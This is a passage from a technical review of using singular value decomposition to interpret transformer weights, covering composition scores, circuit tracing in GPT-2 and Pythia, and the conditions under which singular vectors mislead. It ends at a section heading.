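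Franco and colleagues followed the pattern through training in Pythia-160M, using 12 heads that earlier work had tied to the same task. They measured each token's score relative to the average score of the other tokens, because attention depends only on differences between scores. By the end of training, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for this relative score.

This count is weak evidence by itself. If the 64 contributions were independent Gaussian noise and their total came out one standard deviation above zero, the four or five largest would usually add up to at least that total. A more informative measure is the square of the contributions' mean absolute size, divided by the mean of their squares. It is 1 when all contributions have the same size, about 0.64 for Gaussian noise, and 1/64 when only one of the 64 is nonzero. In Pythia it fell during training,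 much as it did in the toy model. The fall disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values.

The sparsity therefore does not come from a few large singular values. However, the rotated matrix no longer computes the trained head's scores. A stricter control would split the same trained matrix into other sets of rank-one terms and check whether those sums are less sparse.

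In Pythia, the largest contributions often came from the smallest singular values, whereas in the toy model the most important pair had the largest singular value. The theorem may explain this. A feature along a direction of high covariance already produces a large r·u, so the head needs little gain to detect it. The Pythia finding also seems to conflict with the deletion tests in *Small Singular Values Matter*, where removing the smaller singular values of Pythia's query and key matrices did less damage. But those tests decomposed the two matrices separately and averaged over ordinary text, and a direction that is decisive for one kind of sentence may matter little on average.

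Vision models can differ in this respect. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a few of the top singular directions carried most of the interaction between tokens in a transformer trained on labelled images.

The Pythia results come from a single prompt, and not all of the 12 heads became strongly sparse. The GPT-2 results in the same paper cover 128 prompts, but all on the same task. More importantly, sparsity shows only that a head uses few singular directions at a time, not that each direction represents something.

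Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check so far of whether the directions have describable meanings. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they traced the signals that cause heads to attend. Most of these signals used a single singular direction. A language model described each signal based on the text that activated it most, and a judge model then tested whether the description fitted such text better than random text. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is lenient because a vague description can pass, but a signal can also fail because the language model described it badly.

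## Can singular vectors trace how parts of a transformer work together?

The parts of a transformer pass information through the residual stream. One part can influence a later part if a direction it writes to lines up with a direction the later part reads from. Singular vectors give both sets of directions, so it might be possible to tell from the weights alone which parts work together.

### The composition score

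Elhage and colleagues proposed a measure of this alignment in 2021. Let W be the matrix with which an earlier part writes and R the matrix with which a later part reads. Their composition score is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the Frobenius norm. The product RW describes what the later part receives directly from the earlier one, and dividing by the two norms removes the effect of scale.

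R depends on how the later head uses the earlier head's output. In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies, so R is the later head's OV matrix. In key composition, it changes the keys of the tokens that the later head can attend to, and R is the later head's QK matrix. In query composition, it changes the query of the attending token, and R is the transpose of the QK matrix.

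Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, rewrites the score in terms of singular vectors. Suppose the writer has output directions uⱼ with gains sⱼ, and the reader has input directions vₖ with gains σₖ. Let qⱼ be the share of sⱼ² in the sum of the writer's squared gains, and let pₖ be the same share for the reader. Then

C² = Σₖ Σⱼ pₖ qⱼ (vₖ·uⱼ)²

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. The formula holds because the link from the writer's direction j to the reader's direction k has strength σₖ(vₖ·uⱼ)sⱼ. Summing the squares of these strengths and dividing by the two squared norms gives the average.

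For example, in a residual stream with two dimensions, a writer with gains of 3 and 1 has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and a reader with gains of 2 and 1 has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. With these gains fixed, C² depends only on the relative orientation of the writer's output directions and the reader's input directions. If the reader's stronger direction lies along the writer's stronger direction, C² is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it lies along the writer's weaker direction, C² is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If it lies at 45 degrees to both, every squared cosine is 0.5, and C² is also 0.5.

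If one side's directions are random, C² averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, whatever the gains. A unit vector's squared components along d perpendicular axes add up to one, so the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages 1/d, and C² is a weighted average of such squared cosines. The value expected by chance is therefore 0.5 in the example and 0.0013 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

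### Channels inside a known circuit

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on pairs of heads already known to work together in indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when both names have appeared earlier. Earlier experiments on GPT-2 small had shown that duplicate-token heads mark a name that has appeared before, inhibition heads turn this into a signal against copying that name, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

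Known partners did not reliably have higher whole-head composition scores than randomly chosen heads. Merullo and colleagues then split each writing head into its 64 singular terms and scored each term separately. When paired with the mover head, one term of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's terms. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant term each, and the duplicate-token head had two.

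A whole-head score can hide such a channel. Suppose a writer and a reader each spread their gain evenly over 64 directions, with one pair of directions matching exactly and the rest pointing at random. In 768 dimensions, C² for the whole heads is about 0.0015, only 16% above chance. Using only the writer's matching term raises C² to 1/64, which is twelve times chance.

To test whether the model used these channels, the researchers set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head usually cut this difference by 7 to 14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. When they kept only the highest-scoring term in each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the term with the largest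 singular value, it fell to 0.04, so the largest terms mattered less here than the highest-scoring ones.

The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a vector along its dominant output direction. The mover head then attended less to the first name in the sentence when the vector had one sign, and less to the second name when it had the other. The channel therefore carries a position ("first" or "second"), not a name. Random heads and other terms lacked this effect. The researchers could also switch which name the mover head avoided by adding vectors from the duplicate-token head's two-dimensional channel at one of the names.

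Changing attention does not always change the answer. Copying the activity along the inhibition channels from a prompt that called for the other name shrank the score gap between the two names by 97.5%, but switched the model's answer in only 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this task reduced the gap by 111.5% and switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. The singular vectors came close to it without being optimized for the task, though finding them required knowing which heads to examine.

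The model also uses these channels in a harder task, where it reads a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and must name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues steered the mover head to different positions in the list by moving activity around a three-dimensional space of inhibition directions. At around nine or ten objects, the regions for different positions became small and fragmented, which may help explain why GPT-2 small struggles with long lists. With three objects, placing the activity in a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The researchers chose that region using the position of the correct answer, so the gain is evidence of control over the model's answer, not a practical improvement.

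Key composition gave no comparable result. The example was an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which records the preceding token at each position. None of the previous-token head's singular terms stood out when paired with the induction head. A likely reason is that recognizing any token in the vocabulary takes many directions, whereas "first or second" takes one. If so, the connection could still appear in a score for the whole head. Wang computed these scores, and the same previous-token head ranked first for key composition with every induction head in GPT-2 small.

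### A map of every pair

Wang computed the score for every earlier and later part in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, including individual neurons and the embeddings. The main baseline is a random rotation of one side's directions with the gains held fixed. Its average is 1/d, and its variance also has an exact formula:

Var(C²) = 2(Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqⱼ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

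The more evenly a part spreads its gain over many directions, the less its score varies by chance. In the 64-direction calculation above, the standard deviation is 2% of the chance level, so even a small excess over that level counts as significant.

Depending on the model, 70 to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. The figures for GPT-2 small show that many pairs align less than random directions would:

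| Kind of composition | Above chance (%) | Below chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55 | 34 |
| Query | 61 | 27 |
| Value | 25 | 65 |
| Any kind, before training | 2 | 2 |

In two Pythia models with saved checkpoints, many pairs were above chance by training step 1,000, while most of the below-chance pairs appeared later. It is still unclear why value composition falls below chance so often.

These percentages show that training orients heads relative to one another, but not that most pairs exchange useful information. Trained models use some directions of the residual stream much more than others, and two heads that both use one of these directions will score above chance even if their functions are unrelated. This also explains why pairs known to work together did not stand out in *Talking Heads*. In GPT-2 small, the typical above-chance pair in query composition was 18 standard deviations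 above the baseline, so a pair with a single matching direction, at about 8, would not stand out.

Pythia's scores for value composition are easier to interpret than its scores for query and key composition. Its rotary position encoding changes how a query matches a key depending on the distance between their tokens, and Wang's formula leaves this rotation out. Merullo and colleagues considered query and key scores unavailable for models with rotary encoding because of this dependence on distance.

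Wang used a stricter standard to pick out exceptional connections, comparing each pair with others of the same kind that were the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads met this standard. A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities, one of which contained all five heads that behaved most like induction heads.

Wang tested this community of 30 heads on random sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once. The model's loss is much lower on the second copy, and the size of the drop measures in-context copying. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the drop, while doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer typically removed 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, and the other 25 for 72.9%, so the two groups can partly stand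 in for each other. The map had grouped the induction heads with backups that a search for induction behaviour had missed. However, Wang chose this community because it contained heads whose behaviour was already known, and did not discover its function from the weights.

GPT-2 medium gave a similar result, with 93.4% for a community of 47 heads and 2.0% for random sets of heads. The result is less clear in two other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community included 443 of 1,024 heads, too many to describe a specific mechanism. In GPT-Neo, random sets did nearly as much damage as the community.

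Wang also pooled the reading and writing directions of all heads, together with the embedding matrices, and looked for directions that many of them share. From the ten most widely shared, the method selects the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. For GPT-2 this takes only weights. Pythia has no matrix of position vectors, so there the method estimates one from activations. Deleting the two directions throughout the network removed 82 to 96% of in-context copying in six models. For comparison, Wang deleted the two directions along which activations vary most:

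| Model | Copying removed, shared directions (%) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Copying removed, activation directions (%) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 | 1.6 | 87.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 | 3.4 | 88.5 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 | 1.3 | 86.6 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8 | 8.1 | 42.0 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 | 9.7 | 78.0 | 7.2 |
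| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 | 8.6 | 84.5 | 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions had almost no effect in any of these models. Deleting the selected directions, however, also damaged the prediction of ordinary text. In Pythia, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8 to 10 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so Pythia could hardly predict text at all, and its failure to copy is little evidence about copying in particular. The deletion was more selective in GPT-2, although the loss still rose by 1.6 nats, which makes perplexity five times as high.

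### From permitted channels to used ones

A composition score describes what the weights permit, but the input determines whether anything passes through a channel. An attention head passes on only information from the tokens it attends to, so two perfectly aligned parts can still exchange nothing on a given text.

Strong connections seem to be used more than weak ones. For two neurons, the composition score is the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, where chance predicts none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a typical correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

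*Beyond Components* looks for the singular directions that a task needs. The method multiplies each direction in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the originals, while a penalty pushes every mask towards zero. The three tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun ("So David is a really great friend, isn't" should lead to "he") and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one.

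| Task | Directions kept (%) | KL divergence from the full model | Same prediction as the full model (%) | Accuracy, masked / full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7 | 0.21 | 77 | 70 / 79 |
| Later year | 4.8 | 0.23 | 33 | not reported |
| Pronoun | 3.2 | 0.13 | 86 | 75 / 77 |

KL divergence measures how much the predicted probabilities have changed, with zero meaning no change. In the pronoun task, the masked model's predictions were almost the same as the full model's. In the year task, the masked model usually chose a different year from the full model. That year might still have been a valid answer, but without an accuracy figure the result is weak evidence that the kept directions are enough to do the task.

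The masks depend on task data as well as the weights. The researchers fitted them on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts per task and tested them on other prompts of the same type. The model has about 37,000 masks, so even 8.7% is about 3,200 directions. The learned selection preserved predictions better than the largest singular values or a random selection did, but neither alternative was fitted to the data. A fairer comparison would fit masks in the same way to randomly rotated directions.

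In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with a mask of zero carries the activity from a second prompt, which was altered so that the correct answer changes, instead of being switched off. The "kept" directions are therefore those whose activity must differ between the two prompts. The other directions may still be necessary for both, so the results do not show that GPT-2 could run on 9% of its directions.

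In one head in the last layer, for example, the direction with the largest singular value, 22.07, had almost the same average activation when the prompt called for "he" (0.755) as when it called for "she" (0.774), and its mask was nearly zero. This was despite top tokens such as "herself", "Her" and "hers", which suggest a role in choosing pronouns. A direction in the previous layer had a similar word list and a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activation was −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", and its mask stayed at 1.

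The researchers then set the activations along the gender directions to their averages for the opposite gender. This turned 83.5% of "he" predictions into "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions into "he". Fully reversing the predictions both ways required making the change five times as strong. The directions therefore influence the choice of pronoun, but do not fully control it at their normal strength.

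### Circuits for single prompts

A mask describes what a task needs on average. The signal tracing that Franco and colleagues presented in February 2026 works on a single prompt instead. It builds on their finding that a few singular directions often account for a head's attention, and it works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a head that affects the answer and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
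2. Split the residual-stream vector at each token into the outputs of all earlier parts.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction of the head's QK matrix. Every combination of a part and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent the removed signals.

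The method needs one run of the model and no altered prompts. It measures attention after the softmax, the step that makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so a signal counts only if it favours one token over competing tokens. An earlier version did not measure attention after the softmax, and it chose parts and directions separately. For indirect object identification, the average circuit shrank from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small.

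Smaller circuits are easier to read, but they depend on the threshold, which Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. The tracing stops at MLPs, so it can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but not what caused the MLP to produce it.

Comparing circuits across prompts shows that a model can use different circuits for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect object identification fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more groups, which were smaller and followed the wording of the prompts. Averaging the circuits over all prompts would obscure these differences.

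The two groups in GPT-2 small often used the same heads with different signals. When the correct name came second, several heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". An inhibition head wrote a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the mover head attended to the name because the two signals matched. When the correct name came first, the mover head relied on more general cues about sentence structure, and the combined signal at the end of the prompt pointed in largely the opposite direction. This is consistent with the channel in *Talking Heads*, whose sign determines which of the two positions the mover head avoids.

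The same pattern appeared across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task shared many heads. They grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because some signals were specific to one language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance. However, four languages give only six pairs to compare.

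## When do the singular vectors of a single matrix mislead?

Tracing a mechanism through singular vectors works only if those vectors correspond to directions the model uses. The SVD returns a full set of vectors for any matrix, whether or not the model uses those directions. Five conditions can make the vectors misleading: near-equal singular values, mechanisms whose directions are not perpendicular, arbitrary choices of coordinates, directions absent from real inputs, and computations that span more than one matrix.

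### Near-equal singular values

Suppose two terms of a decomposition have the same singular value σ, so their sum is σ(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ). Rotating v₁ and v₂ by any angle within their plane, and u₁ and u₂ by the same angle within theirs, leaves this sum unchanged. The matrix determines the two planes and how it maps one onto the other, but not any single vector in them, so software returns one of infinitely many valid sets of singular vectors.

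Exactly equal singular values are rare in trained matrices, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same problem. The matrix with rows (10.1, 0) and (0, 10) has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.05 rotates the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees. If the first entry is 15 instead of 10.1, the same change rotates them by only 0.6 degrees.

A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 limits how far such vectors can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. If a symmetric matrix changes by E, each eigenvector turns by an angle θ with

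sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap

Here ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the change, and the gap is the distance from the vector's eigenvalue to the nearest other one. Both example matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so their eigenvectors are also their singular vectors. With ‖E‖ = 0.05 and a gap of 5, the angle is at most 1.1 degrees. With a gap of 0.1, the right-hand side equals 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the angle.

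For rectangular matrices, Wedin proved the corresponding result in 1972, and Yu and colleagues simplify it to

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / gap between squared singular values

Because the largest singular value σ₁ is in the numerator, this version guarantees little about singular vectors with small singular values. Wedin's theorem also gives the same bound for the left and right singular vectors, even though one set can be more stable than the other. *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives separate bounds for the two sets.

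The subspace spanned by several singular vectors can be stable even when the individual vectors are not, because its stability depends on the gap between their singular values and the remaining ones. If the matrix with singular values 10.1 and 10 had a third singular value of 2, a symmetric change of size 0.05 could tilt the plane of the first two singular vectors by at most about 1 degree.

Near ties between singular values are normal in the bulk of a spectrum. The random 768 × 3072 matrix with the shape of BERT's MLP output matrix has 768 singular values between 0.55 and 1.66, on average 0.0014 apart. Random changes of that size to the entries are enough to mix neighbouring singular vectors, though they are only 7% of the entries' starting standard deviation. Attention heads can have fewer near ties. In the OV matrices that Millidge and Black decomposed, the 64 nonzero singular values fall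 off roughly exponentially, so few of them are close together.

Muon's flatter spectra leave smaller gaps between the leading singular values, which can make ties more common. But the difference from AdamW depends on the model. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that AdamW collapsed the stable rank of a small language model but not that of a small vision transformer.

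Tied singular values can also be a sign of structure. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" point to the corners of a triangle in one plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the axis perpendicular to it. The matrix of these features has a singular value of 1.41 for the axis and two equal singular values of 1.22 for the plane. The SVD therefore finds the axis and the plane correctly, but the two vectors it returns for the plane are an arbitrary perpendicular pair, and no such pair could match three features 120 degrees apart.

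Ivanov and colleagues prove that in toy models of superposition, features that use up all the available space settle into groups of this kind, each with a single shared gain. The subspace shared by a group may then be the right thing to interpret, because it contains the related features and excludes the rest. A simple check is to add a little noise to the matrix, decompose it again, and interpret individually only the vectors that barely change.

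### Mechanisms that are not perpendicular

Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms, each with a gain of 1. One reads the direction (1, 0) and writes to the first output. The other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the second output. The matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and its SVD is

| Singular value | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.63 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) |

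The first input direction is the sum of the two directions that the mechanisms read, and the second is their difference, both rescaled to length one. The first lies 27 degrees from each mechanism's direction and the second lies 63 degrees from each, so neither is close to a mechanism. A reader could also wrongly infer from the singular values that one mechanism is strong and the other weak.

Only the smaller term distinguishes the two mechanisms. The full matrix maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 0.6) and the input (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1). The first term alone maps both inputs to (0.8, 0.8).

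Unequal gains help the SVD recover only the stronger mechanism. If the first mechanism had a gain of 10, the top input direction would lie within 0.3 degrees of (1, 0). The second singular input direction must be perpendicular to the top one, so it would be 37 degrees from the second mechanism's input direction, (0.6, 0.8). The SVD recovers both mechanisms only if their input directions are perpendicular, their output directions are perpendicular, and their gains differ. In attention heads, even when a singular vector corresponds to a single feature, the other features' covariance can tilt it away from that feature.

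The mismatch is worse when a matrix encodes more mechanisms than its rank. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store sparse features in too few dimensions, some features formed opposite pairs and others formed shapes such as pentagons. A matrix whose columns are five unit vectors in a regular pentagon has two equal singular values of 1.58, so the SVD returns two arbitrary axes for five features.

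Superposition also affects the weights between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, studies a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovers them. Multiplying the compressing and recovering matrices gives a 100 × 100 table of how strongly each feature affects itself and the others. Ideally, each feature would affect only itself, so the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Compression forces some of the off-diagonal entries to be nonzero, and these entries are called interference weights.

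At most 20 singular values are nonzero, and if all 100 diagonal entries are 1, they add up to 100. Their squares then add up to at least 20 × 5² = 500, of which the diagonal accounts for 100. The rest is interference from the off-diagonal entries, which therefore make up at least 80% of the squared norm and have a typical size of 0.2. Interference is smallest when all 20 singular values equal 5, and in that case the SVD cannot single out any direction.

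Olah and colleagues trained two such networks from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights of one network were unrelated to those of the other. In this simple case, a threshold on size would separate most real weights from interference weights. The threshold would fail in a second toy model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and a less regular table of ideal weights, because its real and interference weights overlapped in size. The researchers had seen similar overlap in a language model.

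An interference weight affects the output, but the network would do as well or better without it. One definition therefore counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss. Testing every weight this way takes too much compute for a large model, so the note compares signs that are easier to compute, such as a weight's average effect on real inputs. The note says that all of this should be treated with low confidence. If it is right, a researcher who knew every feature exactly could still be misled by the weights between those features.

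One remedy is to stop requiring the directions to be perpendicular. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts that may outnumber its rows or columns. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They compare it to an SVD that has more terms than the matrix's rank, with the terms chosen by their effects on the rest of the network.

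Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder. For each token, a second network estimates which parts the model needs. The model's output must stay nearly the same when the other parts are weakened, even in the most damaging combination that training can find. A penalty keeps the number of needed parts small.

The number of parts seems to come from the model and not from the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times the usual number, 6,500 to 7,000 parts remained in use each time. The reconstruction is less impressive:

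| Version of the model | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All parts on | 2.72 |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only needed parts on | 2.94–3.02 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training, and 2.94 after about 12%. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. The parts probably approximate mechanisms better than singular vectors do, but they leave out much of what the model has learned.

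Olah and colleagues also raise a more basic objection. Suppose two features lie at opposite ends of one dimension and a layer must double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas two separate parts with a weight of 2 each would add up to 4, so mechanisms that share weights in this way are not a sum of parts.

### Arbitrary coordinates

Different weights can compute the same function. For example, an attention head with two dimensions might have query and key matrices that both have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first row of the query matrix by 10 and dividing the first row of the key matrix by 10 leaves their product, the QK matrix, unchanged, so every attention score stays the same. But the query matrix now has singular values of 10 and 1, and the key matrix has 1 and 0.1.

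This rescaling is one case of the freedom, noted earlier, to transform the query and key weights together by any invertible matrix. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same freedom for each head's value and output matrices. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude that any quantity that changes under such a transformation is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. The subspace of the residual stream that a head reads from stays the same, but the individual singular vectors within it change, as do the spectra of the separate query and key matrices.

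KeyDiff saves memory during text generation by discarding keys that have a high cosine similarity to other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff can discard the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They propose a distance that weights the difference between two keys by the queries the head receives. This distance measures how much swapping the keys would change the attention scores, and is the same in both models.

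The spectrum of a trained matrix is still a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but ask researchers to show that a finding is stable across training runs before they generalize it. Weight decay also reduces the ambiguity by pushing the gains of the query and key matrices toward equality. If it equalizes them fully, the nonzero singular values of each matrix are the square roots of those of their product, and only a rotation, which doesn't affect the spectrum, remains arbitrary. Decomposing the two matrices separately is therefore safer for models trained with substantial weight decay.

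Rotary position encoding rotates a head's query and key coordinates in pairs, so the head has a different QK matrix, W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K, for each distance τ between the two tokens. The plain product W_Qᵀ W_K describes only τ = 0, where a token attends to itself.

The spectrum of the query-key product can differ greatly between token distances. Suppose the query and key matrices both have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). At distance zero, their product has singular values of 9 and 1. At a distance where the position encoding rotates by a quarter turn, the singular values are 3 and 3, so the singular vectors are arbitrary. Decomposing the product without the encoding gives only the distance-zero spectrum.

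Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to change the query and key matrices without changing a head's output. It leaves one scaling and one rotation for each pair of coordinates, or 64 adjustable numbers in a 64-dimensional head, compared with 4,096 without the encoding. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the only other freedoms are reordering the heads and the freedom between value and output matrices, which rotary encoding does not reduce. Since each pair can still have its own scaling, the separate spectra of the query and key matrices remain arbitrary.

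Normalization raises a similar question, because a researcher can fold its learned gains, one per coordinate, into the weights or leave them out. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of every matrix applied to the result doesn't change the model's output. For a layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gains of 2 and 0.5, the singular values are 1 and 1 without the gains and 2 and 0.5 with them. The values with the gains are more meaningful because they don't depend on how the scale is divided between the gains and the weights.

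*ARO* (2026) notes that, with the gains folded in, the whole residual stream can still be rotated without changing the model's output in models with RMSNorm, a common type of normalization that only divides a vector by its size. Stretching the stream in one direction is generally not allowed because it would change that size. Angles between directions in the residual stream are therefore meaningful, unlike angles inside a head's query or key space.

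The spectra of an MLP's two weight matrices can also change without changing the function the MLP computes. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its output weights by 10 cancels the change. The cancellation is exact for ReLU but not for the smoother function in GPT-2. Neurons can't be mixed with one another in the same way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For this reason, *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such symmetries to store models with fewer bits, could not fully absorb a rotation between the MLP matrices into the weights.

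| Change that leaves the function the same | What it alters | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible matrix between queries and keys | Spectra of the query and key matrices | QK matrix |
| Scaling and rotation of each rotary pair | Spectra of the query and key matrices | QK matrix at every distance |
| Invertible matrix between values and outputs | Spectra of the value and output matrices | OV matrix |
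| Moving gain between normalization and weights | Spectra of matrices that read the stream | Matrices with the gains folded in |
| Opposite scaling of a ReLU neuron's weights | Spectra of both MLP matrices | Product of the neuron's input and output weight lengths |
| Rotating the residual stream, gains folded in | Singular vectors on the stream side | All singular values |

For attention, one can decompose the matrix products instead of the individual matrices, and for normalization, one can fold the gains into the weights. For ReLU neurons, one can scale each neuron's input weights to length one and multiply its output weights by the original length. This scaling is a convention, so it makes studies comparable but does not show that the resulting singular vectors are the right ones. Because weights can be rescaled without changing what the model computes, it is also harder to judge a model's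 quality from its spectra.

### Directions that inputs never use

A term of the SVD with a large singular value can contribute almost nothing to the output, because real inputs may have little or no component along its input direction. Plain gradient descent doesn't change how the matrix responds to a direction that is orthogonal to all of the layer's training inputs, because each update is a sum of outer products with those inputs. A moderate singular value may therefore be left over from initialization.

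The comparison by Manvi and Tajreen of whole-matrix singular vectors with directions from blocks of columns gives some idea of the size of the problem. The gap they found in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B also appears at most other depths. Each figure is the average share of a layer's output along one direction, minus the share for a random direction:

| Layer | MLP output, blocks (%) | MLP output, whole matrix (%) | Attention output, blocks (%) | Attention output, whole matrix (%) |
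|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 19.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 34.6 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 20.2 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 38.3 | 10.2 |
| 25 (last) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 14.6 | 5.5 |

The output directions of individual neurons (1.8% in the layer 12 MLP) do about as well as the whole-matrix singular vectors. The blocks have no advantage in the last MLP.

The whole-matrix directions capture more of the output as a set than these averages suggest, because they do not overlap as the block directions do. By default, the method takes two directions from each of 18 blocks and compares these 36 with 36 from the whole matrix. In layer 12, the whole-matrix directions together capture about 54% of the output, a large share for 36 of 2,304 dimensions. The experiment therefore does not show that blocks describe the output better overall. A direct test would reconstruct the output from each set,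 but Manvi and Tajreen report such a reconstruction only for blocks and random directions.

They also report that their method passed on all 182 matrices, seven in each of 26 layers, but they set the pass criteria themselves, and their program tries several block sizes and keeps the best result that passes. Two kinds of matrix failed in their original form. One of them, an MLP input matrix whose outputs the model multiplies by a separate gate, passed once the researchers scaled each neuron by its average gate value. The results come from one model and about 16,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

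A more standard remedy is to multiply the matrix by the square root of the activation covariance before decomposing it, which ranks directions by the output they produce on real inputs. Model compression methods use the same idea. This approach requires data, and a direction that matters only for rare inputs can rank low if the sample contains few of them.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations more directly. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone do not show which parts the model uses. Their method learns sparse features from the residual stream and assigns each one a rank-one part of the matrix. A part is active only when its feature is, and the active parts must together reproduce the matrix's output.

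Cao and colleagues tested their method on one matrix in each of three models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. For an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, they trained 36,864 parts, 16 times the matrix's highest possible rank, with about 32 active per token. A language model then saw four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with these parts and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with parts from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. That method was designed for a small model and trained through the final output, so the gap may partly reflect how poorly it scales. Cao and colleagues also didn't require that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, so their parts have passed a weaker test of whether they are separate mechanisms.

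### Computations that extend beyond one matrix

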